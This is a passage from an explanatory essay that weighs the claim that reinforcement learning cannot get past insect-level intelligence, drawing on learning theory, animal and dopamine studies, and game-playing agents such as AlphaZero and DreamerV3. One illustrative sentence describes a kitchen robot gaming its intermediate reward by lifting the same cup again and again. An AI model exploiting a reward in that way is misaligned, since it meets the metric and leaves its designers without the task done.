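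To reconcile the low information rate with the success of reasoning models, Ord hypothesizes that RL can make models very capable in the areas it trains, but that the shortage of information will lead to less improvement everywhere else. His separate argument about the cost of RL training, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, relies on data that Epoch AI considers limited in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

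### Ways to reduce the cost

Intermediate rewards reduce the amount of exploration needed by rewarding partial success. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for training a small language model to answer questions with a search tool. One rewarded only exact answers, and the other two also gave partial credit. All three raised the model's average share of exact answers, from 9% to between 27% and 31%. The reward for exact answers alone did worst in each of the three repetitions, even when only exact answers were counted. A possible reason is that the training method compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing when they all score 0, but the paper doesn't establish this. The experiments also covered only one model and one set of training questions.

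Intermediate rewards are hard to design because somebody has to know what counts as progress. If a kitchen robot earns a reward each time it lifts a cup, it may keep lifting the same cup and never put it away.

Value bootstrapping, or learning one estimate from another as temporal-difference learning does, helps with delayed reward and credit assignment. Minsky describes an early version in Samuel's checkers program, which compared its immediate evaluation of a position with the evaluation it reached by looking several moves ahead. The program could learn from this difference at every move, not just at the end of the game. However, bootstrapping can't help with the lock until the first success gives some state a value.

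A learned model reduces the number of real attempts an agent needs, because the agent can use the same experience to work out the consequences of many plans. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues analysed estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state, then plans with those estimates. It also values poorly explored actions optimistically, which encourages the agent to try them. A model can be supplied instead of learned, as when DeepMind's AlphaZero plans with the rules of its games. But even with a perfect model of how the lock's buttons work, the agent would still have to search for the combination.

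Demonstrations can eliminate the search. A learner that watches somebody open the lock once can copy the 20 presses. In larger problems, it also has to generalise from the demonstrations to new states. Du and colleagues point out that, in their setting, simple imitation needs only a polynomial number of examples if the features represent the best policy exactly, whereas learning the same policy from reward can take exponentially many attempts. But somebody must already know how to do the task, and imitation alone does little to help the learner surpass its teacher.

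Hierarchy shortens the sequence of decisions. Suppose the learner has already mastered four routines of five presses each, and the combination is four of these routines in some order, possibly with repeats. The learner then has only 4⁴, or 256, combinations to try. The routines also make credit assignment easier, because the learner can judge a group of actions as a unit. However, it first has to discover useful routines, and poor ones may make the right sequence impossible to produce.

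Pretraining makes success more likely from the start. If it lets the model choose each correct press with 90% probability, the model gets all 20 right about 12% of the time and needs about eight attempts on average to open the lock. At 80% it needs about 87 attempts. Each attempt also provides more information, about half a bit when the chance of success is 12%. But pretraining helps only if its data contain something relevant to the task, and general facts about locks won't help a model guess a combination chosen by coin flips.

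### How much of the explosion claim is proved?

Theorists have proved that the experience RL needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps or features, even when the learner has a good representation. This holds for every algorithm that has to learn about the reward by trying actions. But the results are about the hardest problem in a family, so they don't show that most tasks are this hard. Other proofs show that a polynomial amount of experience is enough for problems with few states, and for larger problems with the right structure.

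The proofs also don't support a limit at the level of insects. The number of attempts needed to open the lock doesn't depend on how much intelligence the task requires, and a mathematician with no clue to the combination would need as many as an ant. Adding machinery to the learner wouldn't help unless it supplied information about the combination or found clues the learner had missed. Loosemore's rat and cook would need exponentially many attempts if their tasks gave as little feedback as the lock, but he doesn't show that their tasks do, and a cook can get feedback by tasting the sauce before serving the meal.

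Even without demonstrations, pretraining or a supplied model, pure RL can use intermediate rewards, bootstrapping, and models and routines that the agent learns itself. To prove premise 1, Loosemore would have to show that these methods fail on tasks harder than an insect's, and the existing lower bounds don't show that. The premise is much more plausible under his stricter definition, which excludes almost all machinery, because a learner with only a table of situations and actions can't generalise to a state it has never visited.

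## How much do animals and people learn by reward?

No existing proof shows that reward learning is limited to insect-level intelligence, so the case for such a limit has to rest on evidence from animals and people. In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, Loosemore draws on the history of psychology. He writes that three decades of work on reinforcement as a theory of human thought produced nothing, and that psychologists had stopped believing in it by 1960. Biologists can also test for a limit directly by looking for reward learning in nervous systems of different sizes, from a severed spinal cord to a human brain.

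### What the behaviourists claimed

*Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) is the classic statement of the theory. Under Thorndike's law of effect, a response becomes more firmly connected to a situation when satisfaction closely follows it, and less firmly connected when discomfort does. Under a second law, repetition also strengthens the connection. Thorndike argued that these two laws explain all learning, including speech. In his account, a baby babbles by instinct, adults reward the sounds that resemble words, and the child learns which sound to make in which situation.

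Thorndike recognised that delaying a reward makes learning harder. If turning a button opened a cat's box after one second, he expected the cat to learn quickly, but if the door took 500 seconds to open, he thought the cat would almost certainly never learn. He also allowed for some generalisation, because a new situation could trigger a response the animal had connected to a similar one. But his account differs from temporal-difference learning, which depends on expectations. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst explains, the animal in it never comes to expect anything, and satisfaction only strengthens the bond between situation and response.

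B. F. Skinner studied rats that pressed a bar for food. He could train an animal to do surprisingly complicated things in a short time by rewarding closer and closer approximations to a target behaviour. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he extended this approach to language.

Other behaviourists had more elaborate theories. Clark Hull tried to calculate the probability of each response from several internal quantities, including habit strength, drive (such as hunger) and incentive (*From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*). Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, complains that introductory textbooks leave out this kind of behaviourism and present only the most extreme positions. Loosemore's example of a rat, in which a single number links the lever to the press, is close to Thorndike's theory but leaves out most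 of Hull's.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment that became the standard evidence against the law of effect. *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) describes three groups of rats that ran a difficult maze every day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day. Once the food appeared, the third group soon made as few wrong turns as the group that had been fed from the start, and then fewer. If rats could learn only from reward, the third group should have improved as slowly after day 11 as the first group had at the beginning.

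Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned about the maze without showing it. Tolman concluded that reward affects what an animal does with its knowledge more than whether it acquires the knowledge.

The experiment is weaker evidence than many textbooks suggest. Both unfed groups made somewhat fewer errors even before any food appeared, so something may have been rewarding them. Some theorists proposed that animals have a drive to explore, and that exploring the maze satisfied it. Being lifted out of the maze at the end could also have been a reward. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and counted two claims as errors: that the experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, and that no behavioural theory can explain the results.

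Even if the unfed rats had no reward at all, an RL agent can reproduce what they did. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated an agent in a maze similar to Tolman's. The agent learns a successor representation, a table or network that predicts how often it will visit each place in the near future, with later visits counting for less. It can learn these predictions without any reward. When it finds a reward, it computes the value of an action like this:

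Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) × R(s′)

Here M(s, s′, a) is the discounted number of future visits to place s′ after taking action a in place s, and R(s′) is the reward in that place. Suppose a corridor leads from A through B to C, and the agent has learned that it always walks straight through. With a discount rate of 0.9, a visit to C counts as 0.81 from A, because C is two steps away. If the agent then finds food worth 5 at C, the value of setting off from A rises to 4.05 as soon as the agent learns the new reward. In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, the effect of the food would move back only one place per trial.

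Menezes and colleagues gave some agents 50 unrewarded trials before 50 rewarded ones, and these agents then learned to reach the goal faster than agents that had started with rewarded trials. The model also accounts for a finding that the general idea of "a map in the head" doesn't explain. Rats benefit more from exploring a maze if each unrewarded trial ends at the future food location than if the experimenter removes them from any part of the maze. The agent shows a similar difference because its predictions depend on where its own behaviour usually leads. The match is only qualitative and doesn't prove that rats compute anything of this kind.

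Latent learning therefore refutes the claim that all learning consists of reward strengthening a response. It is compatible with RL that uses a learned model, in which the agent learns a map from experience without reward, and reward determines how the agent uses the map. But it does support Loosemore's view that the supporting machinery matters.

Tolman's best-known evidence that rats have maps has been harder to reproduce. In 1946, he and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked the path and offered 18 others. The rats most often chose a path that led almost straight to the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, examined 46 later experiments and found that only a few reproduced this preference. A light near the food may have guided the original rats. According to the meta-analysis, much other evidence supports the existence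 of maps in the brain.

### Sequences and sentences

Some behaviourists explained a sequence of actions as a chain in which the sensation of each movement triggers the next. In a 1951 paper on serial order, Karl Lashley argued that this could not explain skilled behaviour. A musician's fingers may make 16 strokes a second, which leaves too little time for the sensation of one stroke to trigger the next. People also sometimes say a sound from later in a phrase too soon, as in "queer old dean" for "dear old queen", so they must have prepared the later word before finishing the earlier one.

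Lashley's argument counts against any learner whose next action depends only on its latest sensation. An RL agent with memory can keep track of its place in a sequence and learn a whole sequence as a single action. But it needs a way to represent the sequence, which a reward doesn't provide.

In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) made two objections. The first was that Skinner had stretched his technical terms until they explained nothing. Skinner held that if someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. But if the person had said "Tilted" or "Clashes with the wallpaper", Skinner could have named some other property afterward. Skinner also wrote that a writer may be reinforced by readers who live centuries later. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had come to mean only that X likes or wants Y.

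The objection applies to loose talk of reward in people, but not to a computer program whose reward is a number anybody can read. If we explain every action by a reward, and our only evidence for the reward is that the person acted, the explanation is circular. A theory of reward learning in brains needs a way to identify the reward signal independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

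Chomsky also objected on factual grounds, finding no support for the claim that adults have to shape a child's speech through careful rewards. Immigrants' children can pick up a language in the street, and all children soon understand and produce sentences they have never heard. Chomsky also cited monkeys that learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was 30 seconds of looking out of a window, and young birds that learned to follow a moving object without any observable reward. He still accepted that reinforcement plays a significant part in learning language, alongside observation, curiosity, imitation and whatever abilities children are born with.

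Silver and colleagues reply to the comparison with behaviourism in one sentence, saying that the reinforcement-learning problem allows an agent to construct and use internal state, such as a memory of what it has seen. This is a good answer to Lashley and to latent learning. It is also closer to Chomsky's view than it looks. He had no objection to describing behaviour as a function of everything the organism has experienced, which is how Silver and colleagues define an agent, but he called that merely a definition of the problem. He objected to the extreme simplicity of Skinner's function. Allowing internal state doesn't explain which internal structures a child needs to learn a language or how the child gets them.

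Loosemore is therefore right that psychologists rejected reinforcement as a complete theory of the mind, but they didn't all abandon it. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that even Tolman was continuing an argument among behaviourists, not leaving behaviourism. In the late 1960s, an experiment by Leon Kamin helped to revive the theory. He taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then presented the noise together with a light before the same shock. The rats learned little about the light, because they already expected the shock. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this effect, known as blocking, with an equation in which animals learn only from prediction errors. Sutton and Barto developed temporal-difference learning partly as an extension of that equation.

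### Learning without a brain

Adrian Horridge reported in 1962 that cockroaches could learn without their heads. He paired headless cockroaches and shocked one of each pair whenever its leg dropped below a certain height. Its partner received the same shocks at the same moments, regardless of its own leg's position. When Horridge later shocked each cockroach whenever its own leg dropped too low, those that had controlled their shocks earlier kept their legs up better than their partners did.

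The partner, called a yoked control, gets the same number of shocks, so any difference between the two should come from the connection between leg position and shock. In 1964, Russell Church showed that this reasoning can fail. Animals differ in how strongly they react to a shock, and only the trained animal's reactions determine the shocks that both receive, so chance differences between individuals can produce a consistent difference between the groups. Also, the trained leg is always down when a shock arrives, while the partner's leg may be up, and the same reflex could have a different effect in each position.

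James Grau and colleagues found a similar effect in 1998 in rats whose spinal cords had been cut, so that the brain could no longer communicate with the hind legs. Rats that received a shock whenever a hind leg straightened learned to keep it bent. Their yoked partners did not, and they still failed to learn when they were later able to control the shocks. Rats with no previous shocks could learn. A poor score in a yoked animal can therefore reflect damage done by uncontrollable shocks, so experimenters also need a group that has had no shocks.

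Work on the cells involved has strengthened the case for real learning. In 2024, Simon Lavaud and colleagues reported results from a similar procedure in mice. Switching off one group of inhibitory neurons in the upper part of the spinal cord prevented the mice from learning the leg position, while switching off a different group in the lower part after training disrupted what they had learned. A simple change in the strength of a reflex would not obviously need separate cells for learning and recall.

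These preparations are simple enough to fit Loosemore's idea of where RL is feasible. They also show that a change in only the position of one leg can count as learning from consequences.

### Reward in bees and flies

Insects have neurons that function much like a reward signal. Martin Hammer identified one in the honeybee in 1993. A bee extends its tongue when sugar touches its antennae, and it learns to do the same for an odour that regularly comes before sugar. Hammer replaced the sugar with an electric current that activated a single neuron, known as VUMmx1. When he activated it just after the odour, the bee later extended its tongue to the odour alone, but when he activated it just before, the bee didn't learn.

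This answers part of Chomsky's complaint about circular explanations, because the experimenter can identify the reward signal in the brain and switch it on. But the bee in this experiment got its reward whatever it did, so it learned the value of an odour that predicts sugar rather than which action brings a reward.

In fruit flies, reward learning depends on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. In 2012, two research groups showed that activating certain dopamine neurons while a fly smells an odour makes the fly prefer that odour later, as if sugar had come with it. Adithya Rajagopalan and colleagues (2023) then let flies choose repeatedly between two odours that led to reward with different probabilities. The flies divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards they had received from each odour. This pattern fitted learning rules that compare each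 reward with an expected one, but not rules that use the reward alone, so flies seem to do something more sophisticated than Thorndike's law of effect.

Insects also learn more than the term "insect level" suggests. Olli Loukola and colleagues (2017) trained bumblebees to roll a small ball to a target for sugar. Other bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls. They usually moved the nearest one themselves, so they had not simply copied the movement.

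In 2024, Alice Bridges and colleagues built a puzzle box that a bumblebee could open only by pushing a blue tab and then a red one. The box was a two-step version of the lock, with no feedback before the end. Bees left alone with it for up to 24 days never learned to open it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward after the first step. Some untrained bees then learned both steps by watching the demonstrators, without receiving the extra reward. Either an intermediate reward or a demonstration could therefore solve the bees' exploration problem.

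None of this is pure RL, because evolution has already given a bee its eyes, wings, liking for sugar and ability to navigate by the time it hatches. Studying animals therefore can't test premise 1 in its strictest form, but it can show whether learning by reward stops being useful in larger brains.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked temporal-difference learning to recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. Schultz's laboratory had recorded individual neurons in the midbrain while the monkeys received drops of juice. At first, the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After the monkeys had learned that a light or sound predicted the juice, the burst came at the signal instead of when the juice arrived. If the predicted juice failed to arrive, the neurons fell almost silent when it was due.

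This pattern matches the reward prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. The monkey can't predict when the signal will come, so the value just before it is about 0. When the signal appears, the value jumps to 1 and the error is +1. When the juice arrives, the reward of 1 equals the prediction, so the error is 0. If no juice comes, the error is −1.

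Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) adapted Kamin's blocking experiment to test whether dopamine causes learning, which the recordings alone don't prove. Their rats had already learned that one cue predicted sugar, so they would normally have learned little about a second cue presented alongside it. But when the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, creating an artificial prediction error, the rats did learn about the second cue.

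Dopamine affects reward learning in people too. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2006) asked volunteers to choose between symbols that won money with different probabilities. Volunteers who took a drug that increases dopamine learned to pick the better symbol more often than those who took a drug that blocks some of dopamine's effects.

These findings show that reward learning extends beyond insects. Monkeys and people have a prediction-error mechanism that influences what they learn and choose. But the experiments use only a few cues and give rewards within seconds, so they don't show that the same mechanism could build a person's knowledge from nothing.

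### A rival account of dopamine

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the prediction-error account, in which animals learn to predict rewards from the cues that come before them. They proposed that when something important happens, such as the arrival of food, an animal looks back for events that preceded it more often than chance would explain. On this view, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning.

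Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in mice in tests designed to distinguish the two theories. In one, mice received drops of sugar at random times. A standard prediction-error model implies that the dopamine response should start high and not grow, since the mice can only come to expect sugar more in that place. The response grew with experience, as the new theory predicted. They reported that their theory also did better in the other tests.

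Defenders of prediction errors replied that the result depends on what the model assumes a mouse knows about its situation. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) taught mice that an odour predicted a reward, then added rewards that nothing predicted. The dopamine response to the odour shrank. A temporal-difference model explains this if the mice learn a value for the time between trials. The added rewards make waiting more valuable, so the odour signals less of an improvement. Qian and colleagues found that such a model fitted both behaviour and dopamine, while the backward-looking theory did not.

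The debate is now about how fast animals learn. Dennis Burke and colleagues, from the laboratory that produced the rival theory, found that mice whose rewards came ten times as far apart needed about a tenth as many rewards to learn what a cue meant. In the simplest version of temporal-difference learning, each trial corrects the estimate by a fixed fraction of the error, so spacing out the trials should not have this effect. If the finding holds widely, the number of rewards is a misleading measure of how much experience an animal needs.

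Both theories treat dopamine as part of a system that learns from rewards, but they disagree about the calculation. The prediction-error account still describes many recordings well, though probably not everything dopamine does, and some dopamine signals may not represent value at all.

### Habits and plans

A reward can make an animal repeat an action, or it can give the animal a goal to plan for. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts that Tolman's opponents compared the brain to a telephone switchboard connecting sensations to movements. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes how Tolman's group asked whether a rat that finds its way to food has learned to turn right at the junction or to head for the place where the food is.

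An experimenter can test whether a rat has learned a place or a turn by starting it from the opposite side of the junction, where a right turn leads away from the food. Mark Packard and James McGaugh did this in 1996. After eight days of training, most rats went to the place. After sixteen days, most turned right, as they had in training. They still knew the place, because most went there again when the researchers temporarily inactivated the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in habits.

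Another test is to change the value of the reward after training. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar. Then, away from the lever, they made the sugar unpleasant by pairing it with an injection that caused nausea. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no sugar for it, they pressed less. They had never pressed the lever and received the sugar after it became unpleasant, so a stored habit could not have made them press less. The rats must have known what the lever produced. In further experiments, Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing anyway.

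The best-known test in people is a game with two steps. Suppose option A leads to the left-hand room 70% of the time and to the right-hand room 30% of the time, while option B does the opposite. Each room has its own chance of a prize. You choose A, happen to end up in the right-hand room, and win. A learner that only repeats rewarded choices will choose A again, while one that knows how the game works will switch to B, because B leads to that room more often. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) found that people's choices looked like a mixture of these two strategies.

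Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) questioned that interpretation. When they explained the rules more clearly, with a story, people planned almost all the time. They also showed by simulation that a player who plans with a mistaken idea of the rules can look partly habitual. The original mixture of planning and habit may therefore have come partly from confusion about the game.

Simple reward learning can also be hard to tell apart from memory. Anne Collins and Michael Frank (2012) had people learn by trial and error which button went with each picture. People needed very few attempts with two or three pictures but learned more slowly with six. The limited capacity of memory for recent events could explain this difference, whereas a gradual change in value should not depend on the number of pictures. Collins has since argued that such memory, together with a habit process that strengthens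 whatever people do, rewarded or not, can explain results that psychologists had attributed to RL.

Animals that plan and animals that act from habit both use reward, although Loosemore's strict definition of RL excludes planning. Whether or not planning counts as RL, mammals use more than a store of rewarded responses, even for a task as simple as pressing a lever.

### How far association can go

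Johan Lind, Magnus Enquist and Stefano Ghirlanda think that biologists underestimate simple learning. In 2016, they described a model in which an animal learns two kinds of value. One is the value of a response B in a situation S, and the other is the value of the situation itself. When the response leads to a new situation S′, the animal updates the value of the response:

v(S, B) ← v(S, B) + α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B) ]

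The inborn value u might be the taste of food, and w is the value the new situation has acquired through learning, which a similar rule updates. This is nearly the same as temporal-difference learning without discounting, so the animal can build a long sequence backwards from the goal. The model also relies on inborn tendencies to limit which responses an animal tries, which reduces the exploration problem.

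In 2018, Lind applied the model to experiments in which apes and ravens had seemed to plan for the future. The animals chose a tool they could not use until later, sometimes over a small piece of food they could eat immediately. In the simulations, a learner that could not imagine the future made similar choices, because it had previously earned good rewards with the tool and the tool itself had acquired a high value. An experiment can rule out this explanation only if the animal has had no chance to learn such a value.

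This is a serious objection to many claims about animal reasoning. Association with learned values explains more than its critics have allowed, and it could plausibly account for behaviour well above the level of insects. But showing that a simple mechanism could produce a behaviour doesn't show that it did, and the model fails to predict what Adams and Dickinson's rats did. In the model, the lever keeps its high value until the rat presses it and finds the unpleasant sugar again, but the real rats pressed less before that happened.

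Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind don't extend the model to all of human thought. They argue that people differ from other animals partly in remembering the order of events accurately. In one of their group's experiments, bonobos had great difficulty telling apart short sequences of the same stimuli in different orders, which people find easy. A learner without a good memory for order could hardly learn grammar or follow a recipe.

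### Language and instruction

Reward helps children learn to talk. Michael Goldstein and colleagues (2003) asked some mothers to smile at and touch their eight-month-old babies immediately after the babies made a sound. Other mothers, as a yoked control, gave the same attention at times that did not depend on their babies' sounds. The babies who got an immediate response began to make more speech-like sounds, so Thorndike's account of babbling was at least partly right.

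Reward explains much less about how children learn grammar. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found in 1970 that parents' approval depended mainly on whether a child's statement was true, not on whether it was grammatical. If children learned to speak from this approval, they should have learned to make true statements but not grammatical ones. Chomsky thought the speed with which all normal children learn complex grammars suggests that people are specially designed to learn them. That conclusion is more disputed than his criticism of Skinner, since children might also learn grammar from patterns in the speech they hear. Neither explanation depends on rewarding correct sentences.

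Instruction is even harder to explain with a theory based on reward alone. If someone tells you that the left button pays and the right one doesn't, you can press the left one on your first attempt. You may have learned from past rewards to listen to advice, but you can't have learned from them which button to press. Chomsky made a similar point with the sentence "The telephone is out of order". A listener might respond by repairing the phone, throwing it away or testing it, depending on what they want and already believe.

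Instruction can even override reward. Bradley Doll and colleagues (2009) misled volunteers about which of several symbols was most likely to be correct. The volunteers kept favouring the symbol they had been told about when they should have learned otherwise from the results. According to the study's best explanation, they were still learning from reward, but the advice changed how strongly they learned from results that agreed or disagreed with it.

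Loosemore's student in the library also depends on instruction, because the student learned L'Hôpital's Rule from a teacher or a book. Past success can still affect how long the student persists and whether they open the book. Reward learning reaches far higher levels in people and other animals than in insects, but the higher the level, the more it draws on perception, memory, other individuals and, in people, language.

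## What have agents trained mainly by reward achieved?

Unlike an animal, a computer agent can start with random weights and no examples to copy. Researchers have built such agents mostly for games, which have clear scores and which a computer can play millions of times.

### The Atari player

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described a program that learned to play Atari games. It received only the screen images and the score, and could choose from up to 18 joystick actions. Its neural network learned to estimate the value of each action. The researchers trained a new network on each of 49 games for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. In 29 of the games, the program scored more than 75% as much as a professional tester who had practised for about two hours.

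The program had no demonstrations, pretraining or supplied model, so it meets all three conditions for pure RL. The "other mechanisms" that Loosemore objected to were mainly a network designed for images and a store of recent experience that let the program learn from the same events many times.

It failed at Montezuma's Revenge, which resembles the 20-press lock because the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning anything. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) solved the game with Go-Explore, a program that saves promising situations, returns to them and explores from there.

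Agents can also now learn Atari games from much less play. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues gave a program called EfficientZero two hours of play on each of 26 games. It came close to the level Mnih's method reaches after 500 times as much play.

### AlphaGo and the human games

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned from human games. DeepMind trained one network to predict strong players' moves in about 30 million positions. DeepMind then trained a copy of this network by rewarding it for winning games against itself, and used the resulting games to train a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, a search program used the networks to look ahead.

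DeepMind found that AlphaGo's search worked better with move suggestions from the human-trained network than from its reward-trained copy, perhaps because people consider a wider range of moves. But the reward-trained copy's games produced better estimates of who would win. AlphaGo's strength therefore came from human examples, reward and search together.

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, Go programs had to learn how to judge a position because nobody had found good enough rules for it. Chess programmers could write down useful rules, such as keeping the king safe.

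### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, does not train on human games. It starts with the rules and a single neural network with random weights. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of possible moves. At every position along the way, the program picks the move a with the highest value of:

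Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result predicted by earlier simulations that tried this move, and P is the probability the network gives the move. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and N(s, a) is the number of those that then tried this move. The constant c controls how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. The network gave a queen move a probability of 60%, and 80 simulations have tried it, with an average result of 0.10. It gave a knight move 10%, and four simulations have tried it, with an average of 0.05. The queen move scores 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17 and the knight move scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so the next simulation tries the knight move. If the knight move keeps leading to bad results, its average falls and the program returns to the queen move.

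When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network predicts the result from there. The program uses this prediction to update the averages for all the moves that led to the position. After 800 simulations, it chooses a real move at random, favouring the moves that it tried most often.

AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends. The final result z is +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for a draw. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the following error for the positions in the game, along with a small penalty for large weights:

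(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first part moves the predicted result towards the actual one. In the second part, π(a) is the share of simulations that tried move a, so training makes the network give higher probability to the moves that the search tried most often. If 480 of the 800 simulations tried the knight move, training raises its probability from 10% towards 60%. The improved network guides a better search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

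Self-play also makes exploration easier. Even when both sides play almost at random, some games end in a win, so the first rewards arrive early. The opponent then improves at the same rate as the learner. This provides the graded series of problems that Minsky thought a learning machine would need, and no teacher has to write them.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on about 5,000 specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Critics objected to the conditions Stockfish played under, but AlphaZero also won a later 1,000-game match, winning 155 games and losing six.

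According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero's learned evaluation of positions and moves made up for its much smaller search.

The search was still essential. DeepMind tested this with AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go in much the same way. Removing the search lowered its rating from 5,185 to 3,055, a little below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. This supports Loosemore's second premise, that supporting machinery produces much of the success. The test understates the value of the search, because the network had learned its moves from searches during training. But the same machinery would have learned to lose at chess if DeepMind had reversed the reward.

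### Rules, simulators and pure RL

AlphaZero isn't pure RL, because it plans with supplied rules, which let it work out exactly what would happen after any sequence of moves.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which has to learn its own model of each game. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, another predicts how an action would change those numbers, and a third predicts the next moves and the result. Training only requires the numbers to lead to accurate predictions, so they don't have to describe the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go, which shows that superhuman Go doesn't require planning with perfect rules. It also set a new record on Atari games after up to 20 billion frames per game.

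However, MuZero still practised inside a game program, which supplied the legal moves in the actual position and could start a new game immediately. This gave it the quick, repeatable practice that a simulator provides, even though it didn't use the simulator to predict the consequences of its plans.

Philipp Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot in the real world to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. The robot learned a model from its own sensor data and did most of its practising inside that model. It was rewarded first for being upright, then for standing and then for moving forward. Walking is modest compared with playing Go, but the experiment shows that RL can work without a supplied simulator when the agent learns a good enough model and the reward gives credit for partial success.

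### StarCraft and Dota

In the war game StarCraft II, a player sees only part of the map and may control hundreds of units. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) first learned by imitating human play from 971,000 games, which alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. It then trained by reward for 44 days in a league of agents, some of which specialised in finding weaknesses in the others, and ended up above 99.8% of ranked players. Kahn (2026) writes in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that AlphaStar could beat the world's best players, but this ranking does not show that.

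OpenAI Five learned to play the team game Dota 2 without training on human matches. A match lasts about 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. The program had a memory but did no search. Over ten months, it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games.

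OpenAI's engineers helped make this possible by giving the program about 16,000 numbers describing the game state instead of screen images, and by scripting some routine decisions. They also added rewards for progress, such as earning gold, and limited the game to 17 of its more than 100 characters. The result still counts strongly against the idea that RL can handle only short sequences of actions, although the intermediate rewards meant that the program rarely had to wait until the end of a match to learn something.

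### Many tasks instead of one

DeepMind's agent AdA (2023) is a more direct test of breadth. It acts in a simulated three-dimensional world, where a task might be to bring a black pyramid close to a yellow ball. Hidden rules can turn objects into different ones when they touch. The agent gets several attempts at the same task, so it can use early attempts to find the rules and later ones to apply them.

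DeepMind used reward to train the weights of its agent AdA over tens of billions of steps, on tasks drawn from about 10⁴⁰ possibilities. A separate procedure kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. DeepMind then fixed the weights and tested AdA on 30 new tasks that people had designed. AdA improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players, using only its memory of the earlier attempts. Training by reward had produced a faster way of learning within the network. But all the tasks involved moving and combining objects in the same kind of world.

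DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, handles more varied tasks. With the same settings, it learned more than 150, including Atari games and the control of simulated robots. It learns a world model and improves its policy by simulating the results of its actions in that model. It was the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without human data. Every copy the researchers trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play.

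Finding a diamond in Minecraft requires earlier steps, such as gathering wood and making an iron pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 a reward for each of 12 items along the way and made blocks easier to break. Performance fell much more when they stopped its world model from learning to reconstruct images than when they stopped it from learning to predict rewards and values. DreamerV3 therefore learned how its world works mostly by predicting what it would see, much as Tolman's rats may have learned their maze, and it learned what to do there from reward.

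Junhyuk Oh and colleagues' DiscoRL, also published in *Nature* in 2025, is a partial exception to Loosemore's assumption that the extra machinery in an RL system comes from somewhere other than reward. Programmers usually write an agent's learning rule, such as the temporal-difference formula. In DiscoRL, a second network takes the agent's recent actions and rewards as input and determines how the agent's predictions and policy should change. The researchers adjusted this second network so that the agents it trained earned more reward.

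After training on 57 Atari games, the learned rule outperformed the best human-written rules, including MuZero's. It also worked well in games that were not used to develop it. Reward had produced a general-purpose learning rule, although people had designed both networks and chosen the games.

The table compares these systems. "Scope" means what a single set of trained weights can do.

| System | Human examples | Model used for planning | Scope |
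|---|---|---|---|
| Atari player | None | None | One game |
| AlphaGo | Human games | Supplied rules | Go |
| AlphaZero | None | Supplied rules | One board game |
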